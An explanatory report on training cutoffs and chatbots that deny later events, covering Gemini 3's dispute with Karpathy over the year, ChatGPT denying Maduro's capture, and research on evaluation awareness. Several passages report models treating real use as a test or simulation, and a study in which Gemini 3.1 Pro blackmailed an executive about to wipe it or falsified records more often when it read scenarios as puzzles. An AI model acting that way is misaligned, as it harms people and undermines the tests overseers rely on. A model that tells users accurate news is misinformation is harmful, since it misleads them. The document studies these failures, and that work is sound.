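# Training cutoffs and language models that disbelieve later events

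## What a training cutoff is and what a model is told after it

A training cutoff, or knowledge cutoff, is the date at which a language model's training text ends. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large collection of writing how to continue a piece of text, and chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People use a model for months or years after its cutoff, and its training text contains nothing about the elections, wars and product launches of that period. A well-behaved model's answers include a warning that its information may be out of date. Some models instead produce answers that insist an earlier year is still the present, dismiss real later news as fabricated, or misstate the model's cutoff. These failures have different causes but can look much the same to users.

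### From training to service

Work on a model starts with pretraining, in which the developer collects text and has the model predict it piece by piece. After each batch of predictions, the training software slightly adjusts the model's weights, a huge set of numbers, to improve those predictions. The weights hold whatever the model has learned about the world, but not as a table of dated facts that an engineer could open and correct.

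The next stage is post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant through further training on material such as example conversations and graded answers. Anthropic's (2026) Transparency Hub summary of Claude Sonnet 5.5 describes the two stages in this order. It lists public internet text, public and private datasets, synthetic data from other models and possibly some user data as training material.

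A model's weights normally stay the same after release. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of providers version their models to ensure this. OpenAI, for example, offers dated "snapshots", locked versions whose behaviour should remain consistent, and its developer page *GPT-5.1* lists one for that model, dated 13 November 2025. But the model behind a product name can change. The name "GPT-5.1 Chat" pointed to whichever GPT-5.1 snapshot ChatGPT was using, and in October 2026 Google began routing requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash. So if a chatbot's knowledge jumps forward overnight, it is probably running on a different model.

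Continuous retraining would keep a model's weights more up to date, but *Here's the real reason your AI chatbot keeps getting things wrong*, an explainer in the consumer technology magazine Stuff, gives cost as the main obstacle. It says training takes weeks or months of heavy computing, so companies do it in batches and release each result as a new version.

The context changes from one conversation to the next. It is everything the model receives at run time: instructions, the user's messages, documents and search results. The model uses both its weights and the context to produce each word of its answer, but the context does not change the weights.

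### Three cutoffs and today's date

A model's stated cutoff is the date when, according to its developer, either the training data or the model's reliable knowledge ends. These two dates can be months apart. Anthropic publishes both, and its *Claude Fable 5.1* defines the reliable knowledge cutoff as "the date through which the model’s knowledge is most extensive and reliable". For Claude Fable 5.1, both dates fall in June 2026. For the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable knowledge cutoff is February 2025, but Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the training data. Haiku 4.5's training data therefore covers a month such as May 2025, but thinly.

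Other developers define the cutoff differently or do not state one. Paleka and colleagues point out that a published cutoff may describe only the pretraining data, while post-training adds a little information about the months that follow. They also note that some model families, including Mistral's, have no explicit date. Developers publish the date to tell users when answers become unreliable, but Paleka and colleagues call it a guideline rather than a guarantee. The one firm limit they give is that a model can have no information about events after its own release unless someone edits the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or operator places in the context before a conversation.

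A model's knowledge can also end well before its stated cutoff in some domains. Google DeepMind gives a cutoff of March 2026 in its model card for *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge stops at January 2025, as in the rest of the Gemini 3 family. The two dates are fourteen months apart, and the card does not specify which domains have the earlier one.

It therefore helps to distinguish the stated cutoff from the effective cutoff, which is the date up to which tests show that a model knows a given kind of fact. Researchers estimate the effective cutoff by asking the model about things whose dates they know. It can be earlier or somewhat later than the stated cutoff, and it can differ between kinds of fact, such as sports results and software libraries.

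The self-reported cutoff is the date a model gives when a user asks where its knowledge ends. The model generates this date like any other output, without privileged access to its developer's records. Paleka and colleagues give an example using the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model put its cutoff at October 2023, in line with OpenAI's documentation, and said it had no knowledge of anything from November 2023 onward. When the researchers asked when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that "there is no public record of a specific meeting". After they added one sentence to the system prompt giving the cutoff as November 2023, the model answered the same question by saying that the two had met on 15 November 2023 at a summit in San Francisco.

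The meeting became official only on 8 November, so the second answer may reflect knowledge from after the stated cutoff. But newspapers were already discussing a visit in October, and Paleka and colleagues concede that the model could have guessed the most likely day. Either way, a one-line change to the supposed cutoff changed what the model asserted, though this was only one question put to one model.

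The date of the conversation is different from all three of these dates. A model's weights don't track the current date, so the model has it only if something in the context supplies it, as the system prompts of many products do. Otherwise the model has to infer the date. The simplest guess, the date when the training text ends, is always wrong because people only start using a model after that.

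### How wide the gap gets

GPT-5.1 illustrates the arithmetic well because it was released long after its cutoff and then stayed in service for a while. OpenAI states a cutoff of 30 September 2024 for the model, and its *GPT-5.1 Chat* gives the same date for the version in ChatGPT. OpenAI opened the model to developers on 13 November 2025 (*Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers*, 2025). LLM Reference's *GPT-5.1 Models by OpenAI*, a third-party tracker, dates the model's deprecation in ChatGPT to 11 March 2026.

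| Date | Event | Days after the stated cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | Stated cutoff of GPT-5.1 | 0 |
| 20 January 2025 | Donald Trump's second inauguration | 112 |
| 13 November 2025 | Release to developers | 409 |
| 1 January 2026 | Still answering users in ChatGPT | 458 |
| 11 March 2026 | Deprecated in ChatGPT | 527 |

GPT-5.1 was therefore released more than thirteen months after its stated training cutoff. That cutoff came before the American presidential election of November 2024, so any information about the change of government that followed had to come from another source. In January 2026, when some chatbots denied that American forces had captured Venezuela's president, the gap was between fifteen and sixteen months.

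Newer models are released sooner after their training cutoffs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's cutoff as 30 April 2026, and Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that it launched to a limited group of customers on 3 September, about four months later. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, which has a June cutoff, on 1 September 2026, a delay of two to three months.

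The rest of the gap accumulates while a model is in service. In early December 2026, GPT-6 Astra is seven months past its stated cutoff. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Fable 5.2, which is now a little over five months past it. Gemini 3.8 Flash is about eight months past its cutoff in its fresher domains and twenty-two in its stalest. Amazon's cloud service has committed to keeping GPT-6 Astra until at least 8 September 2027, according to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*. By then the model will be more than sixteen months past its cutoff, roughly as far as GPT-5.1 was in January 2026. Anthropic will not retire Fable 5.1 before September 2027 either. A shorter delay before release gives early users a fresher model, but it helps much less for people still using that model a year later.

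### How later news reaches a model

While a model's weights stay fixed, it can get information about post-cutoff events, those later than its training data, only through its context. That information can come from the system prompt, the user, a supplied document or a search.

The system prompt has the most authority of the four, and developers use it for news. Paleka and colleagues cite a reported system prompt for Anthropic's chat product which stated that Donald Trump was president and had taken office on 20 January 2025. The underlying model's cutoff at the time was November 2024. In a later case, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended access three days later to comply with American export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, so its training could not have covered these events. In August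 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the passage about them that Anthropic had written into Opus 5's system prompt. The passage gives the dates, states that Claude "knows about them only from this notice", and directs the model to confirm the events plainly and not to deny that the suspension happened. It also directs the model to look for newer information when it can search, because the notice will go out of date too.

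A user can easily tell the model what has happened, but the model has no way to check it. People do tell chatbots false things, by mistake or to see what they will accept. A model that believed every announcement of a president's death would be worse than one that asked for a source. The user's word is therefore weak evidence, and some caution about it is reasonable.

A model can get more information about later events from documents. A user may paste in a news article or upload a report, and a coding tool may give the model files with recent dates. The larger current models, at least, usually have room for such documents. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, accepts a million tokens of context (tokens are the words and fragments of words that models process), which Anthropic estimates is roughly 555,000 words.

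Search supplies the same kind of material without the user having to find it. The model writes a query, a separate program runs it, and the results go into the context as text before the model continues its answer. Any of these steps can fail. As Stuff's explainer notes, search helps only if the model uses it. The query may be poor, perhaps because the model put the wrong year in it. The results may also have misleading dates. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and restricted the results to the months before the announcement. They still got a page with a stated publication date of 14 January 2024 that highlighted the prize, which the committee announced in October. Site owners update pages without changing the date at the top, so such a page can mislead a model that uses it to work out when something happened or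 what today's date is.

News that reaches a model by any of these routes lasts only as long as the context. The next conversation starts from the same weights, so the model lacks the news again unless the product puts it back into the context.

### Four kinds of failure

In this report, a model "believes" something if it is disposed to assert it or take it for granted. A stored belief is one the model has from its weights alone. "Believes" implies nothing about inner experience. Developers use the word in much the same way, as when Anthropic describes a test of whether Claude will, under pressure, say something it believes is false.

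If someone asks Claude Opus 5 about the June 2026 suspension and the notice is missing from its system prompt, the model might answer that it has no information about a suspension and that one could have happened after its training ended. This is plain ignorance, which is unavoidable in a model with fixed weights. It does little harm when the model admits it, and a search or a sentence from the user can fix it.

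The model might instead reply that no suspension took place. Nothing in the context supports or contradicts that denial. The model has inferred that nothing happened because its training text doesn't mention a suspension, which is reasonable for a month well inside the training data but not for one after it. GPT-4o's first answer about Biden and Xi has this form. It began "As of now", as though nothing had been recorded after the model's knowledge ended.

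In a third version of the conversation, the user pastes in Anthropic's statement about the suspension and the model calls it a forgery, or a search returns the statement and the model dismisses it as fiction or a test. This is the only one of the four failures in which the model's stored beliefs clearly override evidence in its context, so only this one fits the popular picture of a chatbot refusing to accept the present. The model can be right to reject a statement, since some are forged. To show that a model is resisting evidence, one has to show that it disbelieves genuine reports more readily than their contents and sources warrant.

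The remaining failure is that a model misjudges where its knowledge ends, which can happen even when no news event is involved. A model may report a cutoff a year too early and disclaim knowledge of things it could have answered correctly. It may also place its cutoff too late, or assume that little time has passed since then, and so give an old price or a former minister's name as current. This error also contributes to the other failures. A model that assumes its knowledge runs up to the present has no reason to allow for events it hasn't heard of, so it will treat a report of one as made up.

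The reply alone is not enough to tell these cases apart. A model could say "That did not happen" without having searched, after a search that returned only old pages, or with ten accurate news reports in its context. A screenshot of the conversation seldom includes the system prompt, so it rarely shows whether the model was given the current date, and it often leaves out the text that a search returned.

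## Gemini 3 and the year 2025

On 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told an early-access version of the model the date, and it rejected the date he gave. Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and later ran AI at Tesla. His posts about the exchange spread widely on X, and a news report carried by BusinessGhana describes it in detail. The report relies on Karpathy's own account, since he did not answer the reporter's request for comment.

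Gemini's replies put the year at 2024 and treated Karpathy's claim as an attempt to trick the model. To prove the date, he gave it news articles, images and Google search results, with headlines that included Warren Buffett's last big investment before retirement and a delay to the video game Grand Theft Auto VI. According to Gemini's replies, Karpathy had made the evidence with generative AI, and real Wikipedia entries were machine-written too. The replies also described tiny details in thumbnails from Google Image Search as "dead giveaways".

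Karpathy eventually noticed that he had forgotten to turn on the model's Google Search tool. Until then, all of Gemini's evidence had come from him. With the tool on, the model ran its own searches, confirmed the headlines and reversed its position. "My internal clock was wrong," it wrote, and it apologised for gaslighting him. It also listed other news it had found, including the Philadelphia Eagles' Super Bowl win in February 2025, just after the January 2025 cutoff Google gives for the Gemini 3 family.

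For a while, a stored belief appears to have overridden the evidence in the context, but the model accepted the date as soon as a source other than the user confirmed it. Karpathy also suspected that he had an earlier version of the model with a stale system prompt. If that prompt gave an old date, Gemini had conflicting dates from the developer and the user in its context, and the developer's statement normally carries more authority.

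Outdated prompts can't be the whole explanation, because the same thing happened to people whose prompts were up to date. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, had Gemini 3 edit her drafts with a system prompt that correctly gave the date as 18 November 2025. In its reasoning trace, the model still concluded that it had to treat the newsletter as a "purely fictional scenario", partly because the newsletter mentioned GPT-5, which the model took to be invented. The editing suggestions Blair received gave no sign of this.

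### Correct answers from mistaken reasoning

In February 2026, Jeff Kaufman asked Gemini 3 Pro about current affairs with search working. His post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), which also appeared on the forum LessWrong, quotes the model's reasoning traces. When he asked who leads the Department of War, the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense, Gemini correctly named Pete Hegseth. But its trace described the search results as "throwing up red flags". They had dates in 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term with JD Vance as vice-president, which Gemini interpreted as satire or an alternate reality. Trump and Vance had won the election in November 2024, two months before Gemini's stated cutoff, so its working knowledge seems to have ended before that cutoff.

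Other questions produced similar traces. Asked about the leading language models, Gemini classed GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as speculative. When Kaufman asked about Vance hosting an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show* from the White House, Gemini described the search results in its trace as "almost certainly simulated" and inferred that it was being tested on how it handles information from the future. It took the current date given in the prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence of a test. Asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, Gemini considered whether the clock was wrong or the setting was fictional before settling on a forecast written as if it were current news.

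Kaufman reports that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, after using a lot of time and tokens on these theories. The answers came out right because a cooperative model should report the search results whether they are real news or made up for an exercise about an imaginary 2026. In the trace about Vance, the model explicitly planned to answer as if the supplied data were current and to add a disclaimer only if necessary. The answers are therefore consistent with the reasoning but leave out how the model interpreted the situation.

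Gemini would pass most of these questions if only its final answers were scored. The mistake should do more damage when a real task requires different work from a pretend one. Unlike fiction, for example, a newsletter about real events has to be true as well as consistent, and the editing goals in Blair's trace were "flow, clarity, and internal consistency".

A user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, described a worse result in the forum thread *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*. Gemini was converting the user's website to another format and offered to add links supporting some of the site's claims. Every link the user checked led to a missing page, and the model then explained why it thought 2026 was in the future. Made-up links would do no harm in a story, but they can't support claims on a real website. The model gave its explanation only afterwards, and language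 models also invent links for other reasons, so its mistake about the date may not have caused the bad links.

The traces Google shows users are summaries of the model's thinking, so some of the more colourful wording may come from the summary.

### Why more articles did not help

Karpathy's exchange can be treated as a choice between two hypotheses: either it is November 2025, or the user is deceiving or testing the model. Under Bayes' rule, the odds that the date is real after seeing a piece of evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the date is real divided by its probability if the user is deceiving or testing the model.

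Suppose the model starts with a 1 per cent chance that the date is real, or odds of 1 to 99. The user then produces an article dated November 2025. Someone telling the truth would very probably do that, and so would a deceiver with access to generative AI, say with probability 0.9 in each case. The article therefore multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9 = 1, and they stay at 1 to 99 even after ten such articles.

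The table works through some other cases from the same starting point. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from measurements of Gemini.

| Evidence | Probability if the date is real | Probability if the user is deceiving | Likelihood ratio | Chance afterwards that the date is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One article, easy to fake | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1% |
| Ten articles, easy to fake | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1 | 1% |
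| One article, harder to fake | 0.9 | 0.45 | 2 | 2% |
| Ten harder articles from unconnected sources | 0.35 | 0.00034 | 1,024 | 91% |
| Matching results from the model's own search | 0.9 | 0.001 | 900 | 90% |

Ten articles that are somewhat hard to fake would nearly settle whether it was 2025, but only if they came from unconnected sources. Karpathy supplied all the evidence himself, and someone who can fake one article can usually fake ten, so the later ones add very little.

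A search is better evidence because the user doesn't choose the results. To fake them, Karpathy would have had to control the search tool. The model can also look up things he never mentioned, such as a football score, and check whether unrelated sites agree.

On this analysis, it was reasonable for Gemini not to change its estimate when Karpathy produced another article. Its starting odds were the bigger mistake. People only use a model after its cutoff, so Gemini should have given a high probability to a date ten months past the cutoff before seeing any proof. A model that started at 90 per cent would have stayed there through the easily faked articles, and there would have been no argument.

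The "dead giveaways" are harder to excuse. Evidence that fits both hypotheses equally well shouldn't change the odds, but Gemini treated ordinary details of real thumbnails as signs of forgery, which would push the odds further in the wrong direction.

Search did not remove the suspicion in Kaufman's conversations because the rival hypothesis was a simulated environment, not a lying user. A user can't easily change what Google returns, but the designer of a simulation can write the search results and the system prompt and set the clock. Matching results are then about as likely in a simulation as in reality, so the likelihood ratio falls back towards 1.

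To tell those two hypotheses apart, a model would need evidence that is hard to simulate. Random queries might turn up thousands of pages that agree with one another, many on subjects so minor that a test designer would be unlikely to write about them. The starting odds matter here too, because a model that begins nearly certain it is in a simulation can explain away a lot of evidence.

### Where the suspicion may come from

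All the proposed causes are conjecture as far as Gemini and the year are concerned. They differ in how much indirect evidence supports them.

The simplest proposed explanation is that a model may learn from its training text that passages set after its cutoff are never factual. A model whose data ends in January 2025 has still seen many mentions of November 2025, but these come from forecasts, product schedules, science fiction and misprints that predate that month, and cannot include news reports from it.

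The references to satire, forecasts and fictional settings in the traces fit this idea. So do complaints about an earlier model in the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, where one user wrote that Gemini 2 models either insisted that 2025 was the future or took anything newer than their knowledge for a typo. But all language models have a cutoff and learn from text with this slant. Kaufman was also using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 at work, and he singled out Gemini for this problem. This is only one user's impression, but if he is right, something besides the slant must explain the difference.

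Another possible explanation is training against manipulation. Developers try to protect models from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will process. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists several defences, including classifiers that look for such content and "security through reinforcement". A reader of Kaufman's post wondered whether this work also made the model treat surprising but true material as suspect. That would fit Karpathy's exchange, in which Gemini accused the user of trickery, better than Kaufman's traces, which describe a simulation or a test rather than an attack. There is no direct evidence that this training contributes to the disbelief.

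The best-supported proposal is that models pick up the suspicion from training in artificial settings. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* confirms that the company used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. These tasks often include invented files, people and dates. A model that strongly expected to be in a test would be right during training but wrong after release. Blair speculated that Gemini had so much of this training that it came to treat almost anything as an evaluation. She added that the habit may have raised its test scores, which would have given Google no reason to remove it.

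Google DeepMind's safety report describes a search of post-training outputs that found at least one trace in which Gemini suspected that a long conversation existed to check its memory. In contradictory or impossible situations, the traces showed frustration, sometimes together with the thought that the environment was unrealistic. One of them read "My trust in reality is fading". In a separate safety test, run after training, Gemini was told that the time was 6 a.m. on 22 November 2024, but an email it had just sent showed a time two hours later. Gemini attributed the mismatch to a possible "simulation artifact" and carried on. It was right not to treat the clock as real in that test.

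OpenAI has published firmer evidence about a different model, o3. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya followed o3 through a stretch of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. In alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, the share of samples in which o3 reasoned that it was in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, even though this training included no alignment tasks. Broader reasoning about graders and oversight also increased in both capability and alignment tests, even where the model's written reasoning did not get longer.

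So reinforcement learning can make a model reason more about tests. But o3 was being tested when it said it was, whereas Gemini mistook real news for a test. The cause may also differ between models. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, tentatively traced Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests to its alignment fine-tuning and the o3 version's to capability training.

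### When a model takes real use for a test

Developers test models before release to predict how they will behave in use. The usual worry is that a model will recognise the test and behave better than it otherwise would. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo could not fully complete its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because of such awareness. In Kaufman's traces, the model instead mistook a real person's questions about real events for a test.

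That mistake may be harmful, because suspecting a test doesn't always make models more careful. Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* reports this after putting Gemini 3.1 Pro through three groups of scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In one scenario, Gemini could falsify patient records to get a clinic through an audit. In others, it could look up the answer to a guessing game or blackmail an executive who was about to wipe the model. A second model then read Gemini's full reasoning and judged what Gemini had thought the situation was.

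Gemini acted unethically less often than usual when it took the scenario for a trap or a safety test, and more often when it took it for a puzzle or a simulation. In one trace, Gemini called the executive's affair and the looming deadline "a classic puzzle setup", with blackmail as the solution. Google DeepMind acknowledges that these associations don't prove that Gemini's reading of the scenario caused its behaviour. It also warns that a model that slips easily into puzzle-solving could do the same in real use.

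In its traces, Gemini 3 Pro also described Kaufman's search results as a simulation. His questions gave the model no opportunity to do harm, so any link between doubting the date and behaving badly is an extrapolation. The concern is more pressing for an agent with access to a real mailbox or a company's records, because an agent that believes it is in a simulation may discount the consequences of its actions.

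Confusion of this kind also undermines a check on safety evaluations, in which developers compare how often a model mentions being tested during an evaluation with how often it does so in ordinary traffic. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found similar rates for a model called Beam, except in tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. Similar rates are meant to show that the model isn't recognising the evaluations as tests, but the rate in ordinary traffic must also be low, because a model that suspected a test everywhere would produce similar rates too.

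*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in real ChatGPT conversations and found that it mentioned being in an alignment evaluation in 0.018 per cent of them. The researchers also showed complete conversations to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was an evaluation. The copies labelled 5.38 per cent of the real conversations as evaluations, compared with between 98.9 and 100 per cent of traditional tests. The mislabelled conversations largely involved people informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork, both of which resemble tests.

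The gap between 0.018 and 5.38 per cent is a reason to be careful with figures obtained by asking a model. Blair asked Gemini 3 for the probability that a casual coding task was an evaluation, and got answers between 10 and 65 per cent. The question itself may have caused some of that suspicion. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had six models classify real coding sessions and got average scores of about 0.5, where 1 means a test. Sessions with replies written by Gemini averaged 0.603, compared with 0.410 for Claude Opus 4.5, so the style of the replies also affects the scores.

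Nevertheless, given a random test and a random real conversation, Gemini 3.1 Pro would score the test as more test-like about 87 per cent of the time. A model can rank conversations this well and still mistake too many real ones for tests if it starts out expecting a test. That would be the same kind of error as Gemini made in its starting odds on the date, though Li and colleagues did not examine the connection.

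Telling a model that a conversation is real may not help much. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models still put the probability of an evaluation at 15 to 55 per cent when they were told in the system prompt that they were in deployment. Their estimates were similar or higher with an empty system prompt, so they did not seem to assume real use by default. However, the models were right to have doubts, because these conversations were part of an experiment.

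### Later Gemini models and Google's advice

There is little evidence about later versions. The Antigravity thread is from 2026, but the user identifies the model only as "Gemini Pro". Google DeepMind's study of Gemini 3.1 Pro shows that this model still reasons about whether its surroundings are artificial. However, the scenarios were in fact artificial, and the study did not test whether the model accepts today's date.

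Google's *Prompt design strategies* advises developers using Gemini 3 Flash to add a clause to the system instructions that ends "Remember it is 2026 this year". An earlier version of the clause said 2025, so developers need to update the reminder every year. Google also recommends stating the model's January 2025 cutoff and turning on search whenever the model may need recent facts.

Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that if a developer supplies a hypothetical that contradicts real-world facts, such as a statement that crabs have never existed, the model may fall back on its training data. True news from 2026 can look like such a hypothetical to a model with Gemini 3's cutoff. The guide recommends telling the model explicitly that the supplied material is its only source of information for the session.

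## Chatbots with web search that denied current facts

Turning on search ended Karpathy's argument with Gemini 3, but a chatbot that can search the web does not do so for every question. When it skips the search, it answers from the model's weights alone. This is probably why ChatGPT denied one of the biggest news stories of January 2026 a few hours after it broke.

### The Venezuela test

Early on Saturday 3 January 2026, American forces attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Donald Trump announced the operation on social media hours later (Fortune, 2026). A little before 9 a.m. Eastern, WIRED asked four chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. It used the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini because most people use those. It also asked Perplexity, a search product advertised as giving "accurate, trusted, and real-time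 answers to any question". *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, a post on the technology discussion site Slashdot, quotes the two worst answers at length.

ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." It said that Maduro was still in power and that the user had probably mixed something up, perhaps because of sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, or talk of sanctions or criminal charges that people had mistaken for military action.

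Perplexity answered that no "credible reporting or official records" supported the premise of the question. It said that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025" and that any sensational claims the user had seen probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

The other two products did better. Claude first said it had no such information, then searched and corrected itself. Gemini confirmed the capture and cited sources.

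ChatGPT had made the same kind of mistake in July 2024. The NZ Herald reported that, five hours after the shooting at a Trump rally, ChatGPT denied there had been an assassination attempt, and that it answered accurately by the next day.

### Stale weights or a missing search

WIRED called the denials expected behaviour. The version of ChatGPT it used had a training cutoff of September 2024, so its weights could not contain anything about the raid. In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) repeats the explanation he gave WIRED, that a language model on its own is "inevitably stuck in the past".

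The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in a Columbia Journalism Review article, *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). The article argues that if the cutoff were the real limit, ChatGPT would give outdated answers every time. When the Tow Center asked WIRED's question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. The Tow Center concluded that ChatGPT had been inconsistent about when to search.

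A comparison of the four products supports this. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists January 2025 as the training cutoff for both the Gemini 3 models and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Google and Anthropic were offering at the time. Those models were a year out of date when the raid happened, but Gemini and Claude still answered correctly because they searched the web.

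Searching uses computing power and makes the user wait, so most products do it only for some questions. The Tow Center describes automated routing systems that use a question's wording and context to determine whether to call on extra tools. Companies do not disclose how these systems work. A router can wrongly classify a question as answerable from the model's stored knowledge. WIRED's question may have made that mistake more likely because it contained no date and no word such as "today" or "latest". Questions about why one country invaded another also usually concern history, which a model can answer from its weights.

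A passing remark is even less likely to make a router search. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), a post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, describes ChatGPT denying Maduro's capture months after it happened, when the blogger mentioned it during a conversation about something else. This is one user's account, and it doesn't establish whether ChatGPT ran a search.

Perplexity gave a different reason for its error. Its spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told WIRED that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to the Tow Center, this means that something about the wording or context led the system to use less computing on the question, which could leave it with stale information. On this account, the router misclassified the user rather than the question's need for current news. Outsiders can't check this explanation, but it is consistent with the phrase "as of late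 2025". The latest training cutoff that Suzgun and colleagues list for any model is August 2025, so Perplexity may have retrieved some later information but not that morning's news.

It is harder to tell why ChatGPT's answers improved later that day. Commenters on Slashdot reported correct answers that same afternoon. Marcus also got a better answer within a couple of hours and suspected that OpenAI had patched the problem by hand, though he offers no direct evidence. The router might have responded to the growing number of articles, or the same question might trigger a search on one attempt and not on the next. Single attempts at different hours can't distinguish these explanations, so someone would have had to ask the question many times that morning and record whether a search ran each time.

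The Tow Center still has the better explanation. A training cutoff explains why these products need to search, but not why two failed and two succeeded, or why there was a recovery within hours. The Tow Center calls the failure a product defect and objects to the word "expected", because users then have to guess when a product that advertises live search has not used it.

One test from the same week doesn't fit the routing explanation. On 5 January, a reporter for the Indian news outlet Republic World (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and xAI's chatbot Grok the same questions about the raid. ChatGPT drew on news reports but still called the capture speculative, while the other three confirmed it. If the account is accurate, having the evidence was not enough for ChatGPT to confirm the capture. This was a single test, though, and the Tow Center got a plain, correct answer from ChatGPT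 the same day.

### Why the answer was "no" and not "I don't know"

The lack of a search explains why ChatGPT knew nothing about the raid, but not why it denied the raid. Claude also began without any information and said so. A Slashdot commenter pointed out that nobody would have complained if the chatbots had said they didn't know about recent events.

One likely cause is the same mistake that GPT-4o seemed to make about Biden and Xi. The model may have treated the absence of the raid from its training text as evidence that the raid had not happened, although text from before the cutoff could not have mentioned it.

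Suppose, for illustration, that a model starts with a 1 per cent chance that the United States has captured Maduro since the cutoff, or odds of 1 to 99. A user then asks why it happened. A rumour can prompt such a question, but people ask it far more often when the event is real, say 50 times as often. The odds rise to 50 to 99, or about one chance in three, so the model should say that it doesn't know and search the web. If the model also counts the event's absence from its training text as 1,000 to 1 evidence against it, the chance falls to about 1 in 2,000, and a flat denial seems justified.

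A general habit of suspicion, which might have led the model to take the question for a trick, doesn't fit what Suzgun and colleagues found the following month. They took real news questions and altered one fact in each. In one article, for example, the Center for Progressive Reform had estimated that the White House had started or completed 53 per cent of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The altered question credited the figure to the Heritage Foundation. GPT-5, which has the same September 2024 cutoff as the model WIRED tested, accepted the false premises 64 per cent of the time and answered only 19 per cent of the altered questions correctly, even with search available.

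An OpenAI model missed most small falsehoods, while ChatGPT rejected the true news that a foreign president had been captured overnight. The difference may lie in how surprising each claim was, since a figure credited to the wrong think tank sounds ordinary. Another Slashdot commenter was inclined to forgive the chatbots for this reason, because a person from the turn of the century would not have believed the news either. A model that judges premises by their plausibility will tend to miss ordinary errors and reject the extraordinary news that people most want to check.

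System prompts may also have contributed. Anthropic publishes Claude's, and the version that Suzgun and colleagues quote includes a statement that the model "often can't know either way" about events after its cutoff and an instruction to tell the user so. Claude's first reply to WIRED closely fits that instruction. OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's system prompt, so the two can't be compared directly, and Suzgun and colleagues decline to attribute differences between the products to system prompts.

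The denials were worse than a bare "no" because both chatbots also explained why the user was supposedly confused. In effect, they told someone who had just read an accurate report to distrust it. The Tow Center worries that such answers could persuade people that they have been manipulated. It concedes that Perplexity's answer was technically accurate because it included the words "as of late 2025", but that seems generous. The date applies only to the claim that Maduro was still president, not to the statement that no invasion had taken place.

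### A search engine that had the wrong year

In May 2025, a Reddit user searched Google for "Is it 2025?" and the AI Overview, a machine-written summary that Google places above its ordinary search results, gave the year as 2024. Android Authority's *Don't Google "Is it 2025?" unless you want to laugh* (2025) reproduced the error and noted that the Reddit user's overview had the correct day and month. The search "What year is it?" produced no overview, only a plain box with the right year.

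Google said it was working on an update, and by 30 May the overview usually gave the correct year. In *Google AI Overview thinks it's still 2024, sometimes*, Schwartz (2025) reported that he still got 2024 in around a tenth of his attempts. One reply read "No, it is not 2025. The current year is 2025." The correct replies began "Yes, according to the provided information", although Schwartz had provided none, and he took this wording as a sign of a manual fix. Google may have added the date to the model's context, and the model may have treated it as something the user had said.

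A failure to search is unlikely to have caused the wrong year. The overview gave the correct day and month, which could only have come from the context, and most sources that give a day and month also give the year. If the context included the full date, the model kept the day and month but replaced the year with one from its weights, which would be a small case of a stored belief overriding evidence. However, Google did not say what the model had received, and the wrong year could also have come from an old web page.

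Users of Gemini 2.5 reported something similar that spring. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, one user quotes a reply in which Gemini gave the date as 3 April 2024 "according to my internal system clock". The user's program had written a 2025 timestamp into a file, and Gemini suggested that somebody had set the computer's clock forward.

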